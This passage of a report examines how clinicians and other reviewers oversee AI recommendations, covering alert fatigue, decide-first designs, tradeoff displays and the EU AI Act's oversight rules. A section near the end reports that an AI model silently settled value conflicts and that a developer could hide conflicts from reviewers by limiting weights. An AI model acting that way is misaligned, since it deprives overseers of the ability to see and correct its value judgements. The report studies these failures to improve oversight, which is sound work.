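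So the claim that decisions are more vulnerable than classifications has little support here. Residents also chose the wrong next step in 24 of 150 evaluations when the AI was right, so some of the 18 mistakes might have happened anyway. Two radiologists had set the correct next step for each case, so a resident who weighed avoiding biopsies differently would have been marked wrong.

The clearer finding is that wrong estimates mainly harmed the decisions of less experienced residents. They reduced the accuracy of early-stage residents' next steps from 77.3% to 45.3%, but that of advanced residents only from 90.7% to 89.3%. Early-stage residents were less confident in the wrong estimates than in the right ones, with a median of 3 out of 5 instead of 4, but this doubt evidently wasn't enough to protect their decisions. If the same is true of values, showing inexperienced reviewers that a recommendation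 is debatable won't help much unless they can also judge the alternative for themselves.

### What patients do with the same information

By far the largest body of evidence on showing people options with their tradeoffs comes from patient decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the available treatments and the likely benefits and harms of each, and help patients work out what matters most to them. A decision aid for early prostate cancer, for example, might compare surgery with monitoring and ask patients how they feel about the risk of incontinence and living with an untreated tumour.

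Dawn Stacey and colleagues updated the main review of these trials in 2024 for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The update covers 209 studies with more than 100,000 participants. People who used decision aids knew more about their options and had more accurate expectations of the risks. They were also more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, and less likely to leave the decision to their clinician.

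The last result is the most relevant to rubber-stamping, because it shows that information about tradeoffs can make people less passive. But the aids provide facts as well as help with values, and the trials mostly compare them with usual care, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from showing the tradeoff itself. The aids also generally avoid recommending an option, so patients have no recommendation to approve.

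Patients have much stronger reasons than reviewers to use this information. In the earlier example, a check was worth 80 units to the patient and 0.8 to the reviewer. If weighing two treatments takes 20 units of effort, doing so is worthwhile for the patient but not for a self-interested reviewer. A patient also usually makes such a decision only once, while a reviewer may face dozens of similar cases in a week.

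Patients are also the best source of information about their own priorities. A patient who reads that surgery carries a risk of incontinence can consider how much that would bother them, while a doctor reading the same screen would have to guess or ask. The evidence from decision aids therefore supports showing the tradeoff to patients and passing their answers to the reviewer more strongly than it supports showing the tradeoff to the reviewer alone.

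Researchers can test whether a patient's choice matches the patient's values because both come from the same person. That test isn't available for every kind of review. When a committee allocates a kidney or a manager rejects a job candidate, the people affected want different things, and none of them can decide for the others how much each value should count.

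## Overload, delay and the order of display

Confidence levels, competing options and competing values all give the reviewer more to read. A reviewer with too much to read may dismiss warnings without considering them, put off the decision or fall back on the default, which is whatever happens if they change nothing. On most review screens the default is the AI's recommendation, so a display meant to prevent rubber-stamping could cause it by overloading the reviewer.

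### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Much of the research on frequent warnings concerns prescribing software, which alerts doctors when a drug they order may interact badly with another. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), which pooled 16 studies, put the figure at 90%.

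Override rates have the same weakness as agreement rates, because many alerts are wrong or irrelevant. In the studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. A common reason for overriding was that the patient had already tolerated the drug. Only five of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues looked at clinical outcomes, so it is hard to say how much harm overrides do.

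The usual explanation for overrides is "alert fatigue", but the term covers two processes. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they may become desensitised to an alert they see repeatedly over months. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

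The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference, but that number is a poor measure of how rushed any one visit was.

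If the first estimate holds for any number of reminders, adding more can eventually reduce the number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts 30% of them:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 21% | 42 |
| 3 | 15% | 44 |
| 4 | 10% | 41 |
| 5 | 7% | 36 |

In this example, the fourth reminder does more harm than good. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than changing how many reminders each received, so this is a rough guide at best. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit simple overload.

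Other evidence does point to desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Anthropic's testers also became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many harmless requests in one session. The two processes may well operate together, so that repetition dulls attention within an afternoon even where monthly averages look stable.

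Doctors take some alerts seriously. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process a common group of painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts, with no clear trend between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% when the patient had been prescribed one of these painkillers before, but only about 4% otherwise. This difference looks more like judgement than habit, although the study can't show whether doctors paid attention because the alerts were specific to the patient.

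Flags about values are especially likely to recur. A flag about a doubtful diagnosis concerns one patient's scan, but if a hospital hasn't decided how much survival should count against quality of life, the AI will flag the same tradeoff for patient after patient. The hospital could prevent many of these flags by setting a policy, or by recording each patient's priorities once and using them in later decisions.

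### When a second option makes people choose neither

Reviewers may also avoid difficult comparisons. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, sent written cases to family physicians in Ontario, 287 of whom replied. One case described a patient with osteoarthritis. When the physicians had to decide whether to start one particular drug, 72% prescribed it, but when they could choose between two drugs, only 53% prescribed either.

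This is odd, because a second drug gives physicians another reason to prescribe something without weakening the case for the first. Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that some physicians found it hard to choose between the drugs and so started neither. They found similar effects among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding on neck artery surgery, and among Ontario legislators deciding on hospital closures. They cautioned that such effects are "often mild", according to the Stanford University News Service.

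Later attempts to repeat the osteoarthritis result have failed. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave 190 physicians a version of the case and found no difference between offering one drug and two. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. In May 2024 they gave 402 US physicians an updated version of the osteoarthritis case and a second case about a patient with back pain who wanted more of an opioid. Physicians could keep the existing plan or choose an alternative that included an anti-inflammatory drug.

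| | One alternative offered | Two or more offered |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis: chose an alternative | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain: chose an alternative | 30.5% | 56.4% |

Careless answers could explain some of this increase. A physician who picked at random would choose an alternative 50% of the time if there was one, 67% if there were two, 75% if there were three and 80% if there were four. In the back-pain case, the figure stayed between 55% and 59% with two or more alternatives, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

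Altinger and colleagues suggest that listing several similar drugs may look like a recommendation for that kind of drug. If so, the number of options on each side of a tradeoff could itself influence reviewers. A screen with three treatments that favour quality of life and one that favours survival might push reviewers towards quality of life, even if the three were almost the same treatment.

Consumer researchers have a similar disagreement about choice overload, the idea that people choose less readily, or are less happy with their choice, when they have more options. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero, though results varied widely. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman pooled 99 results in 2015 and concluded that more options do cause overload under certain conditions. Overload is more likely when the options are hard to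 compare, the task is difficult, or people are unsure what they want or want to decide with as little effort as possible.

The two reviews are compatible if extra options help in some situations and hurt in others, because the average effect can then be close to zero even though overload is real. A reviewer with a long queue and a hard tradeoff could meet all four of the 2015 conditions. However, many of the pooled experiments asked people to choose among large ranges of consumer products, while a review screen might show only two or three treatments. With so few, the difficulty of comparing them probably matters more than their number.

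What reviewers do when they avoid a comparison also matters. In the osteoarthritis case, physicians who avoided choosing between the drugs referred the patient to a surgeon without starting either. A reviewer who avoids comparing treatments A and B may approve the AI's choice or, if the screen has no recommendation, leave the case in the queue.

Delay can be useful. Waiting for another scan can reduce factual uncertainty, and waiting to speak to the patient can reveal how much they care about quality of life. But if the reviewer postpones the case without seeking more information, the tradeoff will be just as hard the next day and the patient will have waited for nothing. A trial of an uncertainty display should record what reviewers learned during the delay as well as how many cases they postponed.

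### Making the reviewer decide first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick, intuitive decision so that the person has to think. For example, the software can prompt reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice, make them wait for it, or show it only if they ask.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three in a 2021 experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose how to replace an ingredient high in carbohydrates. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with displays that gave the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more from the designs than people who don't, so the designs may help least with the reviewers most inclined to rubber-stamp.

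Later results show that deciding first leaves plenty of room for deference. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 participants answer 20 questions each about meals for people with diabetes. Everyone answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer:

| | AI's suggestion was right | AI's suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer | 62 of 1,193 (5%) | 94 of 203 (46%) |
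| Corrected a wrong answer | 200 of 481 (42%) | 19 of 283 (7%) |

When the AI was wrong, people abandoned nearly half of the right answers they had already given. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, they still ended with a wrong answer 58% of the time. Their overall accuracy rose only from about 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 77.5% of the time. Since everyone answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse by seeing it immediately.

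Each participant then received one of six kinds of additional support, with 18 people in each group. Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence alongside an estimate of their own (p = 0.004). It did not improve significantly in the group that had to consider questions from the AI (p = 0.302) or in the group that had to state their own confidence and guess the AI's (p = 0.674).

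These tests compared each group with its own earlier answers, so they don't establish that displayed confidence works better than questions. With 18 people per group, they could easily have missed a useful effect of the questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether text or visual explanations improved accuracy. Participants rated the questions lower than text explanations for ease and usefulness, with averages of 3.9 and 5.4. As in the 2021 experiment, people disliked having to do more of the thinking.

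Asking people how sure they are may at least reveal when they are likely to defer to the AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with a missing panel to find. When students disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own answer, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident.

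The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, which came last and didn't make them more accurate. A more confident reviewer may also be less inclined to look further, though this experiment didn't measure that.

When a recommendation involves a value tradeoff, the software could ask the doctor which outcome matters more to the patient before it reveals that it recommends treatment A. The hospital would then have a record of the doctor's own view, which it would otherwise have to estimate with a swap test. But a reviewer who wants to save effort can give any answer and then approve A, much as some participants paid to work independently submitted the AI's answer anyway. Even a sincere first answer may change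 once the doctor sees the recommendation. Nearly half of the Air Force cadets changed their choice about civilian and military deaths after one piece of advice.

When a question appears also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed badly timed alerts, such as those that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. A doctor would probably give more thought to a question about the patient's priorities when choosing a treatment than when looking up a blood test.

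### The best support depends on the task

Cohen and colleagues also compared different kinds of support on two tasks. In one experiment, 100 students each solved ten difficult visual puzzles. In the other, 80 students each answered ten questions from the LSAT, a law-school entrance test with questions about logical arguments. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

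| Support | Accuracy on logic questions | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

On the logic questions, only the group that saw the AI's own explanations did better than someone who copied every AI answer. These students agreed with more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make them defer. They still left over half of its errors uncorrected.

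The results were different for the visual puzzles. Students with any kind of AI support were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for students working alone, but no kind of support was significantly better than another. Students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors and those who saw its explanations corrected 16.2%, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055 across all the groups with AI support).

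The experiments used different AI models as well as different types of problem, so they don't establish that words suit verbal problems and numbers suit visual ones. ChatGPT-5, which answered the logic questions, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities may have failed because they were misleading. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the problem type from that of the model.

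A reader can check an explanation of a logic question by following each step, but an explanation of why survival should outweigh quality of life can contain no mistakes and still be wrong for a particular patient. That explanations helped with the logic questions is therefore little reason to expect them to help reviewers question the weight an AI gives to a value.

### A general warning or one about this case

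A much simpler measure is to warn reviewers once that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants judged tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells.

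The first experiment, with 175 university students, told some of them that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The others, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of samples that participants misjudged among those on which the AI was wrong:

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | Worked without AI |
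|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 29% | |
| 2 | 17% | 30% | |
| 3 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two results are encouraging, but the third experiment repeated the second with a similar number of people per group and showed almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI.

A third group of students in the first experiment was told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, a more reassuring way of stating the 20% error rate. These students misjudged 20% of the samples. The paper recommends emphasising errors over accuracy, but the difference between this group and the students told the error rate was not statistically significant.

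Vicente and Matute also tested whether people kept repeating the AI's mistake after it was switched off. In the third experiment, warned participants then misjudged 15% of the relevant samples, unwarned participants misjudged 24%, and participants who had never had AI help misjudged 6%. They conclude that the warning helped, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had AI help. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

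Most participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. They still needed to know which samples to distrust. A warning that the AI struggled when the two colours were nearly balanced would have directed them to those samples, but the experiments didn't include one.

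The reviewer in the earlier example checks a case only when the chance of error seems to exceed 12.5%. A general warning that doubled the reviewer's estimate from 2% to 4% would have no effect. A warning that raised the estimate above 12.5% would make the reviewer check all 1,000 cases, spending 5,000 units of effort to find 16 errors. Checking only the 77 flagged cases finds about 12 errors for 385 units, or roughly a tenth of the effort per error.

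Still, general warnings cover the errors that case flags miss, and they don't require a way to predict which answers are likely to be wrong. But in a study by Li and colleagues, people who were told that an AI was overconfident also rejected more of its right answers. Vicente and Matute found no such effect, but their task was so easy that participants could see the right answer for themselves.

A general warning about values would be even less useful for choosing cases to check, because "This recommendation depends on value judgements" is true of nearly every treatment decision. If the AI instead shows that treatment A ranks first only when survival gets more than 60% of the weight, the doctor can compare that threshold with what this patient wants. No study covered here has directly compared the two kinds of message.

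### More flags or longer screens

Making reviewers wait for the AI's recommendation, or decide before seeing it, adds time to every case where it applies. A 30-second wait would add more than eight hours to a queue of 1,000 cases, but only about 39 minutes if it applied just to the 77 flagged ones. Reviewers' irritation probably also grows with the number of affected cases, although the experiments described here didn't vary that number.

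Reviewers also dismiss warnings mainly because they see too many. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more per visit and more repeats, so an extra flag can make reviewers less likely to heed the existing ones. This makes it risky to flag every recommendation that some plausible set of weights would reverse. If the switching weights of a hospital's cases were spread evenly from 0 to 1, flagging those between 0.60 and 0.70 would mark 10% of cases, and widening the range to 0.45 to 0.85 would mark 40%.

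Whether reviewers avoid a comparison depends more on what they see in each case, but the evidence doesn't show that avoidance grows steadily with the number of options. Altinger and colleagues found no difference between two, three and four alternatives. Choosing between two treatments that differ on six objectives may be harder than choosing among four that differ on one.

The amount of information is no better a guide to which displays work. Chen, Luo and Sra calculated an information load for each design. Displayed confidence tied for the lowest, at 0.6, and the AI's questions had the highest, at 2.0. This fits the idea that shorter displays work better, but a chart of past performance also had a load of 0.6 and didn't significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.092).

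Reading time depends on the number of flags and the length of each display. If stopping at a flag takes 20 seconds and each item on it takes another 15, two items on each of 77 flagged cases would take about an hour. Six items on each would take about two hours and 20 minutes, and six items on each of 400 cases would take more than 12 hours. A hospital that wants doctors to see the full tradeoff therefore has to be selective about when to show it, and has a strong reason to settle recurring disputes in advance.

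## How to show overseers that an AI's objectives disagree

The procedure below shows doctors the full tradeoff only when the choice of weights could change the decision. The evidence for its steps varies a lot. "Tested" means researchers have tried the step on people or on real judgements, "inferred" means experiments on something similar support it, and "untested" means it is only a proposal.

| Step | Status |
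|---|---|
| A named body, such as an ethics committee, sets the permitted weights and any hard limits | Untested |
| The software flags only cases whose top option changes within the permitted weights | Tested on past judgements, but not with reviewers |
| In a flagged case, the reviewer records a first choice before seeing the AI's analysis | Tested for facts, inferred for values |
| The screen shows how each option scores on each objective | Inferred |
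| The screen puts the switching weight into words and names whoever set the permitted weights | Untested |
| The screen shows factual confidence separately | Inferred |
| The reviewer makes a final choice and states which priority decided it | Untested |
| An auditor checks a sample of approvals and plants seeded cases | Seeded cases tested as a measure, audits untested |

The flagging rule determines how much work the rest of the process creates. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried a version of it on 30,425 comparisons in which people had judged two AI models on four criteria, such as task performance and safety. A formula that weighted the criteria equally picked a winner in 26,710 of the comparisons. In 2,222 of those (8.3%), the formula's winner lost or tied under at least one set of weights that gave each criterion between 20% and 40%.

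These 2,222 flagged cases included 263 of the 487 in which the formula contradicted the person's own overall choice. Where people had named a winner, the formula contradicted their choice in about 13% of the flagged cases and 1% of the rest. The rule would therefore direct reviewers to the cases where their priorities were most likely to differ from the formula's. But it would have missed 46% of the contradictions, and nobody went on to review the flagged cases.

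A committee that sets the permitted weights by answering a few sample questions shouldn't treat the resulting range as final. Pan and colleagues also estimated ranges of weights for 80 people from up to four of each person's earlier choices. For 78 of them, the choices were consistent with some set of weights. But decisions that relied on these estimated ranges contradicted the person's own overall choice in 16 of 106 cases (about 15%), compared with 0.7% of cases where one option was at least as good on every criterion.

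Recording a first choice has reduced overreliance on factual tasks, although people dislike doing it and still abandon many right answers.

Stating the deciding priority should take the same effort whether the reviewer approves or rejects the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The emissions experiment indirectly supports documenting both, because workers who had to type a correction only when they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. A doctor who has to explain only rejections has a similar reason to approve.

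### What the screen would show

For treatments A and B, the doctor would first read the patient's notes and record a choice. The screen would then show this:

> This choice depends on what matters more to the patient. Treatment A offers about 8 more years of life, with quality of life at 40 out of 100. Treatment B offers about 6 more years, with quality of life at 70. A fits better if this patient would give up 30 points of quality of life for two more years; otherwise, B does. A's survival advantage is uncertain and could be as little as six months or as much as three and a half years. The ethics committee allows survival to count for 50% to 90% of the decision but has not chosen a figure within that range. A ranks first above 60%, and B ranks first below it. The software recommends A because its developer set the weight for survival at 65%. You can choose A, B, or neither, or ask the patient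 first. Which priority decided your choice?

The question about two years and 30 points expresses the switching weight of 0.6 in words that don't depend on how the hospital defines its scales. The hospital would still have to explain what 30 points mean in daily life, for example, whether the patient could live at home.

The same calculation could instead be shown as "75% confident in treatment A", because A ranks first under 75% of the permitted weights if they are spread evenly. If the patient would not give up 30 points of quality of life to gain two years, a doctor with the longer text can see that B fits this patient better, but a doctor who sees only the percentage may conclude that A is probably right and would not know from the screen what to ask.

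The uncertainty about survival needs its own line because a doctor who can get a better survival estimate might settle the choice without resolving any disagreement about values. If A's advantage were three and a half years, A would rank first whenever survival's weight was above about 46%, as it is throughout the committee's range. If the advantage were six months, the weight would have to be above about 86%.

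One argument for leaving out the recommendation is that it reflects only the developer's default, since both treatments can rank first within the committee's range. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues against tools that "recommend and defend" and prefers ones that help people reach their own conclusions, for example by explaining tradeoffs. But this is a design argument rather than an experimental result. Keeping the recommendation and naming the source of its weight would let researchers measure whether doctors still defer to it.

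Two experiments come close to testing such a screen. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the US wrote two short pieces with an AI that suggested text. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions on subjects such as trust and religion. Seeing the AI's values reduced the share of text that came from the AI by an average of 20%. People also wrote more distinctive text when the chart showed only the AI's values, but not when it compared those values with their own.

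This is some of the best evidence that information about an AI's values can make people rely on it less. But most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so participants may have become warier of the AI in general rather than noticing value-laden suggestions. Given the result on comparisons, showing doctors their first choice next to the software's may not help.

In the other experiment, reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants agreed with an AI's parole decisions 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so even a large fall would not have shown better judgement.

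Doctors should also be able to challenge the scores. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 comparisons in which one AI response scored at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. People chose the lower-scoring response overall in 16 cases when the scores were their own, and in 780 cases (29%) when the scores were the average of three other people's. A doctor may therefore disagree with the recommendation because 40 out of 100 seems too low for treatment A, even if they accept the weights.

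### The time budget

At two minutes per case, 1,000 cases take about 33 hours. If the 100 flagged cases get 12 minutes each and the other 900 get one minute each, the total is 35 hours. A reviewer might spend two of the 12 minutes reading the notes and recording a choice, two reading the screen, seven talking to the patient and one recording the decision.

The budget depends heavily on how many cases the software flags:

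| Cases flagged, out of 1,000 | Total time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 26 hours |
| 100 | 35 hours |
| 200 | 53 hours |
| 400 | 90 hours |

The procedure stays within the original two minutes per case only if the software flags about 9% of cases or fewer. If switching weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the software would flag 40% of cases under the committee's range of 50% to 90%. The real share could be much lower, because often one option is at least as good as the others on every objective, so no choice of weights can put another ahead. That was true of 78% of the comparisons of AI models, though objectives may conflict more often in comparisons of treatments.

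Even at 35 hours, the extra attention to flagged cases takes time away from the unflagged ones. Suppose the AI makes a factual error in 2% of the 900 unflagged cases, and a two-minute check finds 80% of errors while a one-minute check finds 60%. Reviewers would then miss between three and four more errors by using the shorter check. Better decisions in the 100 flagged cases would have to make up for that.

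### Reviewers may impose their own values

Asking reviewers to weigh objectives lets them apply values that their organisation or the law would reject. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. About a third worked alone. The others had help from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a generic one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

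The professionals who had an AI also saw how much weight it gave each characteristic, in the same format as a table of their own preferences. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They still followed it about as readily as others followed the fair AI, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. Showing them the weights and warning them therefore wasn't enough to prevent discrimination. Because everyone with an AI saw its weights, the experiment can't show whether people would have followed the generic AI even more without seeing them.

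Personal preferences also influenced choices, about as much with an AI as without one. In follow-up sessions, 13 of the professionals discussed their decisions. Participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

An organisation shouldn't rely on reviewers to notice a forbidden weight. In hiring, for example, the permitted weight for gender should be zero, so that reviewers don't have to decide how much it counts. When several weights are acceptable, the organisation can assign flagged cases to reviewers at random and compare their choices. If two doctors each review 50 such cases and one chooses longer survival at least 20 percentage points more often, chance is an unlikely explanation. The doctors may have different values or may have interpreted the patients' wishes differently, and their stated priorities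 could help show which.

### Organisations may use the screen to shift blame

A hospital could permit a very wide range of weights, show doctors every conflict and then hold them responsible for whatever they chose, using the record to prove that they had seen the tradeoff. This concern is serious because reviewers already have reasons to fear disagreeing with an AI.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after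 the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, 53% said so.

Recording a first choice may therefore protect doctors as well as encourage them to think. But the radiologist who read the scan twice did more work, so the jurors may have been rewarding effort rather than independence. The case also had a right answer, unlike a choice between survival and quality of life.

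Penn State also reports earlier work in which jurors were less likely to hold radiologists liable if the radiologists had agreed with the AI, so approval is the safer choice for a reviewer who worries about being sued. Jurors who were told the AI's error rate perceived less liability. A record showing that both A and B were within the hospital's permitted range might similarly protect a doctor who rejected the recommendation, but none of these experiments tested that.

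Naming whoever set the range makes it harder for the hospital to pass all the responsibility to the doctor. If the ethics committee leaves the choice open, the screen records that. The hospital should also send a conflict back to the committee after enough similar cases, for example 20. Otherwise doctors would keep taking the blame for a choice the committee had left open.

### The AI or its maker may decide which conflicts appear

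Reviewers can't weigh a conflict that the software doesn't show them. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol, a leading AI model, judge pairs of responses in which each response was better on at least one criterion, without telling it how to trade off the criteria. In 400 trials, it named a winner 176 times. In 119 of those, it gave no reason for putting one criterion ahead of another, even though its own scores showed the conflict each time.

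When the researchers instructed the model to leave such conflicts undecided, it named no winners in 400 trials. But this instruction can't help if the model's scores don't show the conflict. In a separate test, four people had agreed that each of 23 pairs of responses involved a conflict. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers, because it had scored one response at least as high as the other on every criterion. A hospital can have ordinary software calculate the switching weights, but somebody still has to check the scores used in the calculation.

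The permitted range of weights can also hide conflicts. In 756 of the comparisons of AI models, three criteria favoured one model and the fourth favoured the other. If no criterion can count for more than 40%, the three always outweigh the fourth. Pan and colleagues then let safety count for up to 55%, which left 238 of these cases undecided because safety alone could outweigh the other three. A developer who limited safety to 40% could have kept all 238 conflicts from reviewers without altering any scores.

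Some value judgements come even earlier. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that an AI system can turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score before anyone sees the options. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a conversational tool for exploring tradeoffs and acknowledges that it assumes its objectives cover everything relevant and doesn't systematically detect missing ones. A display with the same limitation could give a precise switching weight for survival against quality of life but omit the burden on the patient's family.

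The body that sets the permitted weights should therefore also control the list of objectives, and the software's maker should have no vote on either. Reviewers need a way to report that an objective is missing. An auditor could also give a random sample of unflagged cases to people who score the options from scratch, then count how many conflicts the software missed. Reviewers can't do this themselves because they never see a warning on those cases.

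### Fixed weights and panels

A hospital could avoid most of this work by choosing one weight. If it set the survival weight at 65%, the software could recommend A over B in every such case without asking the doctor about values. For 100 flagged cases, this would save about 18 hours compared with the full procedure. Patients with the same prospects would also get the same recommendation, whoever reviewed their case.

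That consistency is valuable when people compete for something scarce, such as a donated kidney, but much less so when the choice affects mainly one person. A patient who wouldn't give up 30 points of quality of life for A's extra two years gains nothing from learning that the hospital treats everyone alike. Fixed weights suit allocation better than personal treatment decisions, but even in allocation people need a way to appeal.

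Panels are another option, but they take more staff time and improve consistency only slightly. Suppose 60% of a hospital's doctors would choose A for a certain kind of patient and 40% would choose B. If each patient gets one doctor at random, two identical patients will receive different treatments 48% of the time. With randomly chosen panels that decide by majority, the figure is 46% for panels of three and 43% for panels of five. If each doctor spends 12 minutes per case, 100 flagged cases take a panel of three 60 hours of staff time, compared with 20 hours for one doctor.

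These figures are for panels that vote without discussion. Discussion might improve the members' reasoning or reveal something one doctor missed, but it might also let the most senior person decide. A panel's time is probably better spent setting the permitted weights for a whole class of cases, leaving individual doctors to find out what each patient wants.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't prescribe a particular display. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's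 autonomy and the context.

Article 14 doesn't mention weights or competing objectives, though a provider could argue that reviewers need to know that a recommendation depends on a survival weight of 65% to interpret it correctly. The article also requires two people to separately verify matches made by certain remote biometric identification systems, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. That rule addresses a question of fact and doesn't suggest that every value tradeoff needs more than one reviewer.

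These requirements do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The law firm White & Case says in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay gives businesses time to implement technical standards, many of which are still in development.

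*AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the medical-technology trade body MedTech Europe, confirms that the high-risk requirements still cover medical technologies, despite the industry's lobbying. However, a pending revision of the EU's device rules could make those rules the main framework instead, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to civil aviation products, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

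The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A doctor who has one minute per case and no way to question the ethics committee's range arguably lacks that support. Draft Commission guidelines, as described by the law firm Arthur Cox, state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the rules.

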